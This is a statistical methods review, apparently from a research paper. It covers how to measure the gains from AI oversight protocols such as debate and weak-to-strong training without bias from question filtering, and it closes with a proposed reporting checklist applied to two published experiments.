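The same problem affects a measure from research on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up as a stand-in for people who train models smarter than themselves. They compared three accuracies: the weak supervisor's, that of the strong student trained on the supervisor's answers, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct answers. The share of the gap that the student closes is

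performance gap recovered = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak).

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap when GPT-4 learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level model, but only about a tenth when models learned to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

These figures depend on the difficulty of the test items as well as on the training. Suppose the weak supervisor has an ability of 0 on the logistic scale, the student 1 and the ceiling 2. The student has then covered half the distance in ability between the supervisor and the ceiling.

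| Difficulty of items | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 92.2% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 6.7 points | 0.72 |
| −3 to 3 | 50.0% | 64.9% | 78.2% | 28.2 points | 0.53 |
| 2 to 3 | 7.8% | 18.6% | 38.0% | 30.2 points | 0.36 |
| 3 to 4 | 3.0% | 7.8% | 18.6% | 15.6 points | 0.31 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 7.8% | 6.7 points | 0.28 |

The same three models recover anywhere from 28% to 72% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, depending on the questions. The gap barely changes when the questions are moderately hard, but it shrinks quickly once they are too hard for the ceiling model as well. Keeping only the questions the weak supervisor gets wrong can inflate the share of the gap recovered, just as keeping only those the judge gets wrong inflates a protocol's gain.

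A small gap also makes the ratio noisy. If the student's and the supervisor's accuracies each have a standard error of 2 points, their difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points. An error of that size alone moves the ratio by 0.09 when the gap is 30 points and by 0.57 when it is 5. Two-option questions make this worse because guessing halves the gap.

Published experiments have run into these limits. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one ceiling model scored only 7.4% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. The gap between the weak model and the ceiling could not exceed 7.4 points, so each point of student accuracy changed the ratio by at least 0.14. The paper leaves the ratio blank where the weak model beat the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no useful pattern in how the ratio varied across weak models, and its main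 results report accuracy instead.

The ratio can change sign when the test items change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted photographs, so the ratio was negative for those 11. Corruption makes images harder to recognise, but it also changes them in other ways, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

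Researchers can avoid dividing by a tiny gap by choosing two models that are far apart in performance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose their pair partly for its substantial gap. Teams of AI agents then raised the share of the gap recovered on a test of chat preferences from 0.23, the best result of two human researchers, to 0.97. A large gap makes such a result more stable but doesn't ensure that it transfers to other models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on a production model, it added only 0.5 points, a gain within the noise. They suspect that the production model's own preferences gave the method too weak a signal.

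*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also reports the distance between student and ceiling in points. Its best method averaged 0.1 points above the ceiling on familiar data and 5.5 points below it on unfamiliar data. Using points avoids dividing by a small number, but distances in points also depend on difficulty. In the table of hypothetical models, the student is 13 points below the ceiling on the full pool and 5 points below it on the hardest items, even though it recovers the smallest share of the gap on those items.

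## Choosing items by difficulty without biasing the estimate

Adaptive tests choose questions by difficulty and still estimate ability with little bias. A computer picks each question based on the person's earlier answers, so stronger test-takers soon get harder questions. Test makers must first estimate each question's difficulty from other people's answers, a step called calibration.

The simplest version uses the logistic curve from the previous section, where the chance of a correct answer, *P*, depends on ability minus difficulty. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, used this loop to test an AI agent:

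1. Start with an ability estimate of 0.
2. Calculate *P* for every item not yet asked.
3. Ask the item with the most information, *P*(1 − *P*).
4. Score the answer and re-estimate ability from all the answers so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the test reaches its planned length.

An item's information measures how much its answer narrows down the ability estimate on average. It peaks at 0.25 when *P* is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when *P* is 0.9, because we learn little from an answer that is easy to predict. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information), so forty items at *P* = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.32 units of ability, and forty at *P* = 0.9 give 0.53.

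Suppose a judge's ability comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge gets an item of difficulty 0 right, and the estimate of the judge's ability rises to 0.40. The next item has a difficulty of about 0.40, the judge gets it wrong, and the estimate falls to 0.07.

Guessing changes which questions are most informative about a judge's ability. On two-option questions where a judge who doesn't know the answer guesses right half the time, information peaks at only 0.09, at an accuracy of 81%. A judge who scores close to 50% is mostly guessing, so the answers provide almost no information about ability. Filtering two-option questions until an unaided judge scores at chance leaves the most room for a protocol to help, but makes the questions nearly useless for comparing judges.

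### Why the ability estimate stays nearly unbiased

The probability of a whole test record is a product with two factors for each question: the chance that the rule picks that question, given the earlier answers, and the chance of the answer, given the question's difficulty and the judge's ability. The rule depends only on the earlier answers, which are already in the record, so the first factor is the same for every possible ability. It therefore doesn't affect which ability makes the record most likely, and the estimate is the same as if someone had fixed the list of questions beforehand.

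This works because the calculation includes every answer that influenced the selection, whereas a baseline computed from the selection run leaves out the answers to the discarded questions.

Raw accuracy on an adaptive test is a poor measure of ability because the test soon gives each judge questions with a difficulty close to their ability. Judges with abilities of 1 and −1 would both answer about half of these questions correctly, even though the second judge's questions are much easier. On a pool spread evenly over difficulties from −3 to 3, they would score 65% and 35%.

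The same thing would happen to a protocol gain. If unaided judges and judges with a debate each took an adaptive test, both groups would score about 50%, and the raw gain would be near zero however much the debate helped. She and Lin avoid this problem by reconstructing the score on the full test. They estimate the agent's ability, calculate *P* for each question it did not attempt, and average these predictions with the observed results.

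### Capitalisation on chance

The item ratings are estimates with errors of their own, which the argument above ignores. Van der Linden and Glas point out in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* that picking the best items from a pool, as an adaptive test does, tends to favour items whose estimation errors make them look better than they are. Statisticians call this capitalisation on chance.

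The risk of bias is greatest in models that also estimate an item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so overestimating an item's discrimination by 20% makes the item look 44% more informative, and the computer picks it more often.

Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations based on a real test of English grammar. They calibrated pools of 197 or 788 items on samples of 500 to 2,000 simulated people. With 788 items and 500 people, more than 90% of the items chosen for some average test-takers had overestimated discrimination. In tests with randomly chosen items, about half did.

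Ability estimates were nearly unbiased, with errors averaging between −0.2 and +0.1 units, but the tests looked more precise than they were. With 500 people in the calibration sample, the calculated information was about 30% too high, and close to 40% too high at one ability level. A 40% overstatement makes the reported standard error about 15% too small. With 1,000 people, the information was still overstated by 12% to 24% for mid-range abilities. The overstatement also grew as the item pool became larger relative to the test, because a larger pool contains more items that look more informative than they are due to estimation error.

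Choosing items only by how closely their difficulty matches the test-taker's ability almost removed the overstatement, but it made the ability estimates less accurate. Olea and colleagues prefer a method that starts with nearly random items and gives information more weight as the test goes on. This method reduced the overstatement without losing accuracy.

The simplest model doesn't estimate discrimination, but errors in its difficulty estimates can still cause bias. A strong judge's test consists of items with high estimated difficulty, and some of these seem hard only because the calibration sample happened to get them wrong. The judge does better on them than the model predicts, so the ability estimate comes out slightly too high.

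### What one difficulty scale leaves out

An adaptive test also assumes that the same items are hard for everyone. Calibrating item difficulty on people and then testing a model judge would be risky, since several studies have found little relationship between human and model difficulty within a subject. If the difficulties differ, the judge's ability estimate would depend on which items the computer happened to choose.

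Even with a perfect scale, the best items for measuring a judge's ability may be of little use for evaluating a protocol. A question that the judge gets right half the time is useful for measuring the judge's ability, but if the expert doesn't know the answer either, we can't use it to measure how well debate conveys the expert's knowledge. And if debate harms judges on easy questions, an adaptive test for a strong judge will seldom include the questions needed to detect the harm. A reconstructed score would hide it, because the model assumes that debate adds the same amount of ability at every difficulty.

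Where that assumption holds, the best questions are slightly harder than those chosen for the unaided judge. If a protocol adds one unit of ability, the gain is easiest to measure on questions half a unit above the judge's own ability, where accuracy rises from 38% to 62%.

### Shorter benchmarks for language models

She and Lin compared adaptive testing with simpler methods on a data-analysis agent in daily use. The agent's full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They calibrated the items on 287 past runs, then used the next 287 runs to check how well part of the test predicted the full score.

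| Average error in the full score | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |
| Fixed subset spread over difficulties | 2.65 points | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 points | 1.37 points |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 points | 1.03 points |

With 100 questions, adaptive testing on a single scale was no better than random sampling. Modeling the agent as having several separate abilities cut the error by a third, even though all the runs came from versions of one agent. A single scale would probably fit even worse across judges as different as people and language models.

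She and Lin nevertheless used the fixed subset because it is simpler to run. To build it, they sorted the questions by difficulty, divided the list into equal groups and took the middle question from each. This method keeps easy questions in the test, unlike a filter that keeps only hard ones.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix software bugs. Grouping the tasks by past results and sampling from each group reduced the median error by 31% to 51% compared with random sampling. But with subsets of 5% or 10% of the tasks, the worst error for a single run still reached 14% on a typical draw and 35% on a very unlucky one.

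The paper's own method also compares the logs of what the agent did on each task and picks the most typical tasks in each group. With a tenth of the tasks, it kept the median error below 5% and cut the cost by about 90%.

Both of these fixed subsets work as long as results on the chosen questions are similar to results on the questions they represent. That assumption is reasonable when developers retest an agent after a small change. It is weaker for an oversight protocol, because debate can help much more on some questions than on others with the same unaided accuracy.

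### Splitting the answers

The most direct remedy for regression to the mean is to split each item's answers randomly into two parts. The experimenter uses only the first part to choose items, then uses the second to report accuracy on the chosen items.

Suppose each item in the Beta(2,2) pool from the section on regression to the mean now has ten answers. An experimenter uses five of them to select items, keeping those that at most two people got right. The kept items have an accuracy of 24.3% in those five answers and 35.7% in the other five, which is their true accuracy. Splitting the answers this way makes the selection slightly less precise. If the experimenter had used all ten to choose the harder half of the pool, the kept items would have had a true accuracy of 34.3%, but there would be no unused answers from which to estimate it.

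Splitting assumes the two parts are independent once the item is fixed. This holds for ten people who answered separately, but not for ten runs of a model at temperature 0, which are copies of one answer. For a model, the experimenter should vary the wording and the order of the options between the two parts. Splitting also cannot reveal errors in the answer key, because both parts are marked against it.

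Van der Linden and Glas propose cross-validation, a form of splitting, for adaptive tests. Olea and colleagues describe a related method that calibrates the pool twice on separate samples, then uses one set of ratings to choose items and the other to estimate ability and precision. This requires either collecting twice as many calibration responses or basing each rating on half as many.

### New judges and placebo prompts

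With human judges, the experimenter can rerun the baseline with new people, as described earlier. This requires roughly twice as many judges and assumes only that the new judges come from the same population as the original ones.

A model judge at temperature 0 would repeat its mistakes if asked the same questions again, so its baseline should come from a placebo prompt. This prompt has the length and layout of the protocol but none of its useful content. The experimenter could insert a debate about an unrelated question, or a transcript in which each expert repeats that their own answer is right without giving reasons. The gain is then accuracy with the real debate minus accuracy with the placebo.

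Suppose an experimenter keeps only the 300 questions that a model judge got wrong. The judge then gets 36 of them right (12%) with a placebo transcript and 120 (40%) with a real debate, a gain of 28 points over the placebo. Measured against the original prompt, the gain would be 40 points, because the questions were chosen so that the judge scored zero with that prompt.

An extra run of a model takes little compute, but irrelevant text used as a placebo may confuse the judge and lower its accuracy, which would make the real debate look better. An experimenter can check for this by running the placebo on a random sample of the whole pool, where it should leave average accuracy about the same. Rewording the question without adding text gives a second baseline that avoids this distraction.

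Neither new judges nor a placebo makes the result apply to questions that the filter removed, such as those the judge already gets right.

### Shrinking difficulty estimates

If collecting new answers is too expensive, the experimenter can correct each item's old score by pulling it towards the average of the item's pool, which statisticians call shrinkage. For an item with *k* correct answers out of *n*, the corrected score is (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*), the formula from the earlier section, but the experimenter first has to estimate *a* and *b*.

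They can do this from the spread of the scores. Let *m* be the average score in the pool and *S* the variance of the items' observed scores. Part of *S* is noise, and the variance of the true accuracies is

*V* = (*nS* − *m*(1 − *m*)) ÷ (*n* − 1).

Then *a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *V* − 1, and *a* is *m* times that sum. With five answers per item, an average of 50% and an observed variance of 0.09, *V* is 0.05, so almost half of the observed variance is noise. This makes *a* + *b* equal to 4 and *a* equal to 2, which matches the Beta(2,2) pool.

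Shrinkage can change which items look hardest when some have more answers than others. In this pool, if two people answered an item and both missed it, its raw score is 0%. If ten people answered an item and nine missed it, its raw score is 10%. After shrinkage, the first item has an expected accuracy of 33% and the second 21%, so the second is probably harder despite its higher raw score.

The calculation takes little work, but it requires the answers to every item in the pool, including those the experimenter discarded. Shrinking all items towards one average would also be wrong if half came from a carefully edited exam and half from an unchecked collection, which is the mistake that distorted ImageNet-v2. The calculation corrects the expected accuracy of people like those in the selection run, but their answers still can't serve as a baseline for different judges.

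She and Lin use a version of shrinkage when they fit their models. They assume in advance that item ratings follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme ratings based on little data toward the average.

### Sampling every item with a known probability

The remedies so far give an unbiased estimate for the kept questions. To estimate the gain over the whole pool, the experimenter can favour hard questions without excluding easy ones. Each question gets a known probability π of entering the experiment, and its result is weighted by 1/π. A question with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore represents ten questions like it. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

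Suppose a pilot study divides a pool of 1,000 questions into 200 hard and 800 easy ones. The protocol raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on the hard questions and lowers it from 95% to 93% on the easy ones.

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 200 | 800 |
| Questions sampled | 100 | 80 |
| Probability of selection, π | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight, 1 ÷ π | 2 | 10 |
| Average gain | +20 points | −2 points |

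The true gain over the pool is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 points. A plain average over the 180 sampled questions gives 10.2 points, more than four times the true gain. With the weights, the hard questions contribute 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 and the easy ones contribute 10 × 80 × (−2) = −1,600. Dividing their sum, 2,400, by 1,000 gives the true gain of 2.4 points.

Suppose the experimenter had sampled no easy questions. Their selection probability π would be zero, so the weight 1 ÷ π would be undefined. The protocol's average gain over the pool would be 2.4 points if it lowered scores on easy questions by 2 points, and 5.6 if it raised them by 2. The experiment's results would be the same in both cases, so the experimenter could not distinguish them by reweighting the hard questions.

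Outside knowledge can narrow the range but not eliminate it. If the experimenter knows that unaided judges score 95% on the easy questions, the protocol can add at most 5 points there, so the gain across the whole pool is at most 8 points. The lower limit is −72 points, which would occur if the protocol made judges fail every easy question. Testing the protocol on a few dozen easy questions would be far more informative than this calculation.

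The estimate stays unbiased even if some of the pilot's difficulty labels are wrong, because every question still had a known chance of selection and the gain is measured on new answers. Poor labels only make the estimate less precise. This is a major advantage over a filter, where an error in the difficulty estimate changes the result.

Precision depends on how the experimenter divides the sample. If two different judges answer each question, one aided and one unaided, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 points. A simple random sample of 180 questions would have a similar standard error, 3.2 points. Including more hard questions is still useful if the experimenter also wants a separate estimate for them, because it reduces that estimate's standard error from about 11 points to 7.

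Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for the whole pool. It makes each group's share of the sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. In this example, that means about 60 hard and 120 easy questions, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Although the hard questions are more informative, two-thirds of the sample should be easy ones because the pool contains so many of them.

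### Active testing

Active testing uses the same idea to reduce the number of labels needed. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) estimate a model's average error when an expert can look up the correct answers to only a few items. They noticed that labelling the items on which the model is least certain overstates its error, because those items are harder than average.

Their solution is to pick items at random with unequal probabilities. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each item, and likely errors get a higher probability. After each label, the experimenter can retrain the surrogate. The *m*-th item to be picked gets the weight

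1 + (*N* − *M*) ÷ (*N* − *m*) × (1 ÷ ((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1),

where *N* is the size of the pool, *M* the number of labels the experimenter can afford and *q* the item's chance of selection at that step. If all remaining items are equally likely, the weight is 1. In a large pool, an item that was twice as likely as that gets a weight of about one half. The average of the weighted errors is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, provided that every remaining item has some chance of selection.

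Retraining a surrogate after every label is too slow for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) prepared the surrogate only once, by putting a few labelled examples in its prompt. They found that the surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. On text-classification tasks, their method typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling.

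The method did badly in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter model was used to test another version of itself on film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced this to many wrong labels. When both models give the true answer, the surrogate predicts no error, so the item is unlikely to be selected and gets a large weight if it is. If the label on a selected item is wrong, that single false error can dominate the estimate. An oversight experiment with faulty answer keys would have the same problem. The method's confidence intervals were also slightly too narrow, containing the true value 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

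In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also had problems with large weights when they tried the method on models that write out their answers. The method did no better than random sampling, even with an improved measure of uncertainty. The surrogate was often confident about items that were hard for the tested model, so those items got low sampling probabilities and very large weights.

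Liu and colleagues therefore weight questions by group instead of individually, so that one surprising question cannot dominate the estimate. They ask the surrogate each question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much its answers vary in meaning. They then draw a random sample from every group, with sizes set by an approximate version of Neyman allocation. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping as long as at least one question is sampled from each group. On tests including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the method reduced the average squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels, and needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision.

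Predictions can also help after sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a powerful model's predictions to remove the predictable part of each item's error, so random selection adds noise only through the remainder. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In tests on image classification and numerical prediction, the method's confidence intervals reached the intended reliability with substantially fewer labels.

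None of these papers measures an oversight protocol, and the selection rule would have to change to measure one. Kossen and colleagues favour items on which they expect errors, but a question that the judge will get wrong with or without a debate contributes nothing to the gain from debate. An oversight experiment would do better to favour questions on which the debate is likely to change the verdict, in either direction. A cheap model judge could predict which questions these are before the experimenter pays human judges. The savings would probably be modest, as they were for Liu and colleagues. Grouping questions also seems safer than giving each its own weight, because nobody knows how well a model's reactions to debate predict a person's.

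### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

If overseers in real use check only suspicious answers, all other answers have no chance of being checked (π = 0). The overseers will then miss errors that two experts share or that an AI makes with confidence.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose a simple remedy in which a judge reviews every answer that an auditor model flags as wrong, and reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the answering model nor the auditor sees it, so the auditor cannot hide errors by not flagging them. The estimate of the overall error rate counts each flagged answer once and each reviewed unflagged answer 1 ÷ ρ times.

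Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, 60 of which are wrong, and misses 45 wrong answers among the other 900. With ρ = 10%, a judge who makes no mistakes reviews about 190 answers and finds about 64 or 65 errors. The raw error rate among reviewed answers is about 34%, but the weighted estimate averages 10.5%, the true rate. Its standard error is about 2 points.

The estimate quickly becomes unreliable as the judge reviews fewer answers. With ρ = 1%, the judge reviews about nine unflagged answers, and there is a 64% chance that none of the 45 missed errors is among them. The estimate would be 6% if the judge found none of these errors and 16% if it found one. The estimate is still unbiased over many repetitions, but that does little to help an overseer who runs the procedure once.

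Agarwal and colleagues stress that the method estimates the error rate according to the judge, not the true error rate. If the judge and the expert share a blind spot, reviewing more answers will not reveal it. They also note that the judge may be more or less accurate on flagged answers than on answers overall. Their experiments use programming problems that a computer can check, so the review procedure remains untested.

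### Picking the best of several systems

Researchers can also introduce bias by choosing among protocols, for example by trying several debate formats or judge prompts on the same questions and reporting the best score. That score is probably too high, because the top protocol is likely to have benefited from luck (the winner's curse). If five protocols all have a true accuracy of 70% and each runs on its own sample of 128 questions, the best of the five will score nearly 75% on average. When all five use the same questions, they share some of the luck and the bias is smaller.

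Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, offer a correction called SIREN for developers who search for the best prompt. The developer first ends the search and fixes a shortlist of candidates. Then the procedure is:

1. Take a set of questions that played no part in the search, and split it at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on one half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
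3. Measure the candidates on the other half, and average their scores with those weights.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the published experiments, and average the results.

A resampling step gives confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty from the choice. The method assumes that the questions are independent draws from the target population and that the shortlist stays fixed. It also requires running every shortlisted candidate on an extra set of questions.

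Zhang and colleagues tried it with eleven language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They searched for prompts at random and with DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically. The table shows how far the result was from a reference value under three ways of reporting it.

| Questions and search | Best score on the same data | Winner chosen on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
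|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random | +3.06 points | +2.25 points | −0.01 points |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | +0.67 points | −0.05 points |
| Law, random | +1.90 points | +1.17 points | +0.08 points |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | +0.08 points | −0.20 points |

These figures favor SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. With the published settings, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlist. A truly better prompt should score above that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps for the other methods partly reflect this difference in what the methods measure.

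The difference between the first two columns is a better estimate of the winner's curse. Both methods pick a single winner, but only the first scores it on the same data used to pick it. The best score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher in all four rows. Even this difference may slightly overstate the bias, since picking a prompt using half of the questions will sometimes miss the best one.

A bias of less than a point can still change the result of a close comparison. For mathematics prompts found at random, the best score on the same data correctly indicated whether the tuned prompt beat the default in only 21 of 44 cases, judged by the same reference value. SIREN's gentle weights also help when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, intervals for SIREN's weighted score contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time, but those for a single winner did so as little as 90% of the time.

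An experimenter who must recommend one debate format needs that format's score, not the score of a weighted mixture. The simplest solution is to choose the format on half of the questions and report its gain on the other half. With 128 questions and an accuracy of 70%, this raises the standard error of the final accuracy from 4.1 to 5.7 percentage points. A pilot study that chooses the format using separate questions from the same pool avoids this loss of precision, but requires more questions and judges.

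## What an oversight experiment should report about its questions

Readers can account for a difficulty filter only if the researchers describe it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test on unusual patients, and have had a reporting standard for such studies since 2003.

### Existing standards

That standard is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist for studies that compare a medical test with the best available method of diagnosis. The current version, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, has 30 items. Several of them concern how patients came to be in the study:

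- the eligibility criteria
- how researchers identified possible patients, for example by symptoms or by earlier test results
- whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series
- a diagram of how many patients remained at each stage
- how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and what the other patients had instead

Bossuyt and colleagues explain that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. In an oversight experiment, the selection run corresponds to an earlier test. A question that most hurried readers have missed is like a patient whose family doctor has already ruled out the obvious causes.

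Two newer standards cover AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is for developers who publish results on their models' chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human comparison should explain why and give another reference point. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies to AI evaluations more generally. Its entries include the source of the items, how representative they are, why the answer key is valid, and what the developers did about contamination (a model having seen test questions during training).

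The rule about differences between the two tests is useful for oversight experiments. For example, Khan and colleagues gave their unaided human judges different questions from the judges who read debates. The paper's appendix reports this difference, so readers can allow for the extra uncertainty.

### Evidence that reporting standards work

Bossuyt and colleagues write that studies reported 1.4 more of STARD's 25 items on average (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2) after its first version appeared. This gain is small, and a comparison over time cannot show how much of it was due to STARD.

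Many researchers still leave out checklist items. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care. The studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five cited STARD. However, 72 of the 74 gave their eligibility criteria, and 72 explained how they identified possible patients. Researchers in this field seem to describe patient selection routinely, even when they don't cite the checklist.

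There is less evidence that reporting standards help in AI. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports. STREAM came out after those reports, so the comparison can't show whether the standard helps.

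A checklist for oversight experiments would therefore probably have a modest effect. It would also take little work to fill in, since researchers already know most of the answers when they write their papers.

### A proposed standard

The table below is our own proposal, not an established standard. The sample sizes in it are rough minimums.

| Point | Reason | Minimum acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
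| 1. Target population | A gain on hard questions may not hold for others | A sentence naming the questions that the conclusion covers |
| 2. Pool and filters | The counts show how strong the selection was | The starting number and the number left after each filter |
| 3. Selection run | A few noisy answers exaggerate difficulty | Who or what answered, with model versions, settings and answers per question |
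| 4. Use of the answer key | Overseers have no key, and filters that use one can collect wrong keys | Yes or no for each filter |
| 5. Fresh baseline | Scores from the selection run are biased | New unaided answers to the kept questions or a random sample of them |
| 6. Overlap | Selecting on a model's own errors distorts its score | Any model or person in both the selection run and the experiment, and any close relatives of the tested models |
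| 7. Breakdown of results | An average can hide harm | The gain in at least two difficulty bands, and accuracy for right and wrong expert answers separately |
| 8. Random sample or weights | Kept questions cannot reveal what happens on discarded ones | Results with and without the protocol on 100 random questions from the pool, or weights based on known selection probabilities |
| 9. Audit of the key | Checking only disputed questions misses shared errors | An independent check of 50 random kept questions, including undisputed ones |
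| 10. Wrong answers and instructions | Judges may adjust to how often the expert is wrong | The share of wrong answers and the exact instructions to judges |
| 11. Item-level data | Others can check the selection and reweight the results | An identifier, the selection results and any verdicts for every question, including discarded ones |

Huang and colleagues, who built OpenTWBench, give a good example of point 2. For a companion test based on Taiwan's national exams, they began with 629,343 extracted questions. They list 13 reasons for removing questions, from 265,736 reprints of earlier questions to 25 entries with no question text. Subtracting these removals leaves exactly the 255,854 questions they published.

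The count should also include runs that failed. Jiang and colleagues report that 6 of 72 debates failed in one combination of test, judge and experts, and they calculated accuracy from the rest. Debate scored 41.7% there, compared with 66.2% for disagreement resolution. Because they report the failures, readers can work out that debate would have scored only about 47% even if the judge had been right in all six.

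For point 3, researchers should explain how they turned a model's reply into an answer. Huang and colleagues scored the same model on the same civics questions in two ways. Accuracy was 20.8% when a program searched free-form replies for an option letter, and 93.9% when the prompt told the model to put its answer in a marked box. A filter that keeps the questions a model gets wrong would have kept 79% of them with the first method and 6% with the second, and most of the extra questions would not have been hard for the model.

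Point 4 applies to the choice of judges too. Khan and colleagues reduced 30 candidate judges to 21 without using the answer key, by dropping people who often disagreed with the others or explained their verdicts poorly. An overseer could do the same in real use. This selection still favoured accurate judges, because ranking the candidates by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

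An experiment should use one set of answers to assign questions to the difficulty bands in point 7 and a separate set to measure the baseline. Otherwise, regression to the mean will inflate the gain in the hard band and shrink it in the easy one.

An audit of 50 questions (point 9) gives only a rough estimate of the share of wrong keys. If the auditors find five wrong keys, the true share could be from about 4% to 21%. If they find none, it is probably below 6%. The auditors should answer each question before they see the key, so that the key doesn't influence their answer.

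Some test makers can also check answer keys without experts. Huang and colleagues found 31,312 groups of repeated exam questions and compared the official answers within each group. They flagged 27 groups, but only two were real conflicts between keys. This check doesn't depend on any model's answers, so it covers questions where every model's answer matches the key. It misses errors that the examiners repeated each time the question appeared.

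Exact instructions (point 10) can help explain a result. The prompt Jiang and colleagues print for disagreement resolution tells the judge to rely on logical coherence rather than knowledge of the subject. When the experts agree, the judge must confirm that their shared reasoning is sound. These instructions may partly explain why the judge accepted nearly every agreed answer, though a weak judge might have done so without them.

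Researchers should also describe how they spread the wrong answers across sessions. Khan and colleagues chose the consultant's side at random each time instead of giving every judge an exact half-and-half split. With an exact split, a judge who had agreed with the first several consultants would have had reason to distrust the rest.

### The standard applied to two experiments

The next table applies the standard to Khan and colleagues' debates on QuALITY stories and Jiang and colleagues' experiment on 620 disputes. "Not in the paper" means that the main text and appendices don't give the information, though the released code might.

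| Point | Khan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target population | Tasks where experts can give verified evidence | Expert-level questions on which two models disagree and one is right |
| 2. Pool and filters | Five filters listed; final sets of 200 questions for people, and 400 and 291 for models | 620 disputes kept, with counts for each test; starting numbers not in the paper |
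| 3. Selection run | QuALITY's annotators: five hurried readers and at least three careful ones per question | One answer from each of two named expert models |
| 4. Use of the answer key | Yes, in three of five filters | Yes, exactly one expert had to be right |
| 5. Fresh baseline | Yes; for people, on a separate batch of 24 questions | Yes, on the same questions |
| 6. Overlap | No models in the selection run; human judges recruited separately | The experts selected the questions; two of the three judge models come from OpenAI, as does the expert GPT-4o |
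| 7. Breakdown of results | Consultancy split by right and wrong answers; spread of accuracy across questions | Results by test and by strength of judge |
| 8. Random sample or weights | No; test questions all come from the filtered set | No; a second run used a balanced subset of the disputes |
| 9. Audit of the key | Manual check of each question and answer pair in the human tests; review of all 161 wrong verdicts | Not in the paper |
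| 10. Wrong answers and instructions | Half of consultancies on average; no feedback to human judges after training | Half of the experts' first answers; prompt for disagreement resolution printed in full |
| 11. Item-level data | Code, question sets and debates from the human trial | Link to a code repository |

Both teams took a new measurement of the judges' baseline, which is the most important safeguard against regression to the mean. But neither team tested a protocol on a random sample of its pool, so their results can't show whether debate or disagreement resolution harms judges on the discarded questions.

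The missing starting numbers matter most in Jiang and colleagues' paper, because readers can't calculate the overall gain without them. The paper also names its models without dated versions, so a later team might not be able to reproduce the selection run.

The unaided baseline has a smaller problem. Each judge answered each question only once, at a temperature of 1. The appendix describes this setting as deterministic, but answers vary from run to run, which adds noise to the baseline without biasing it.

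An audit would be especially useful for this experiment because 168 of the 620 disputes (27%) come from Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers have found many wrong answers.

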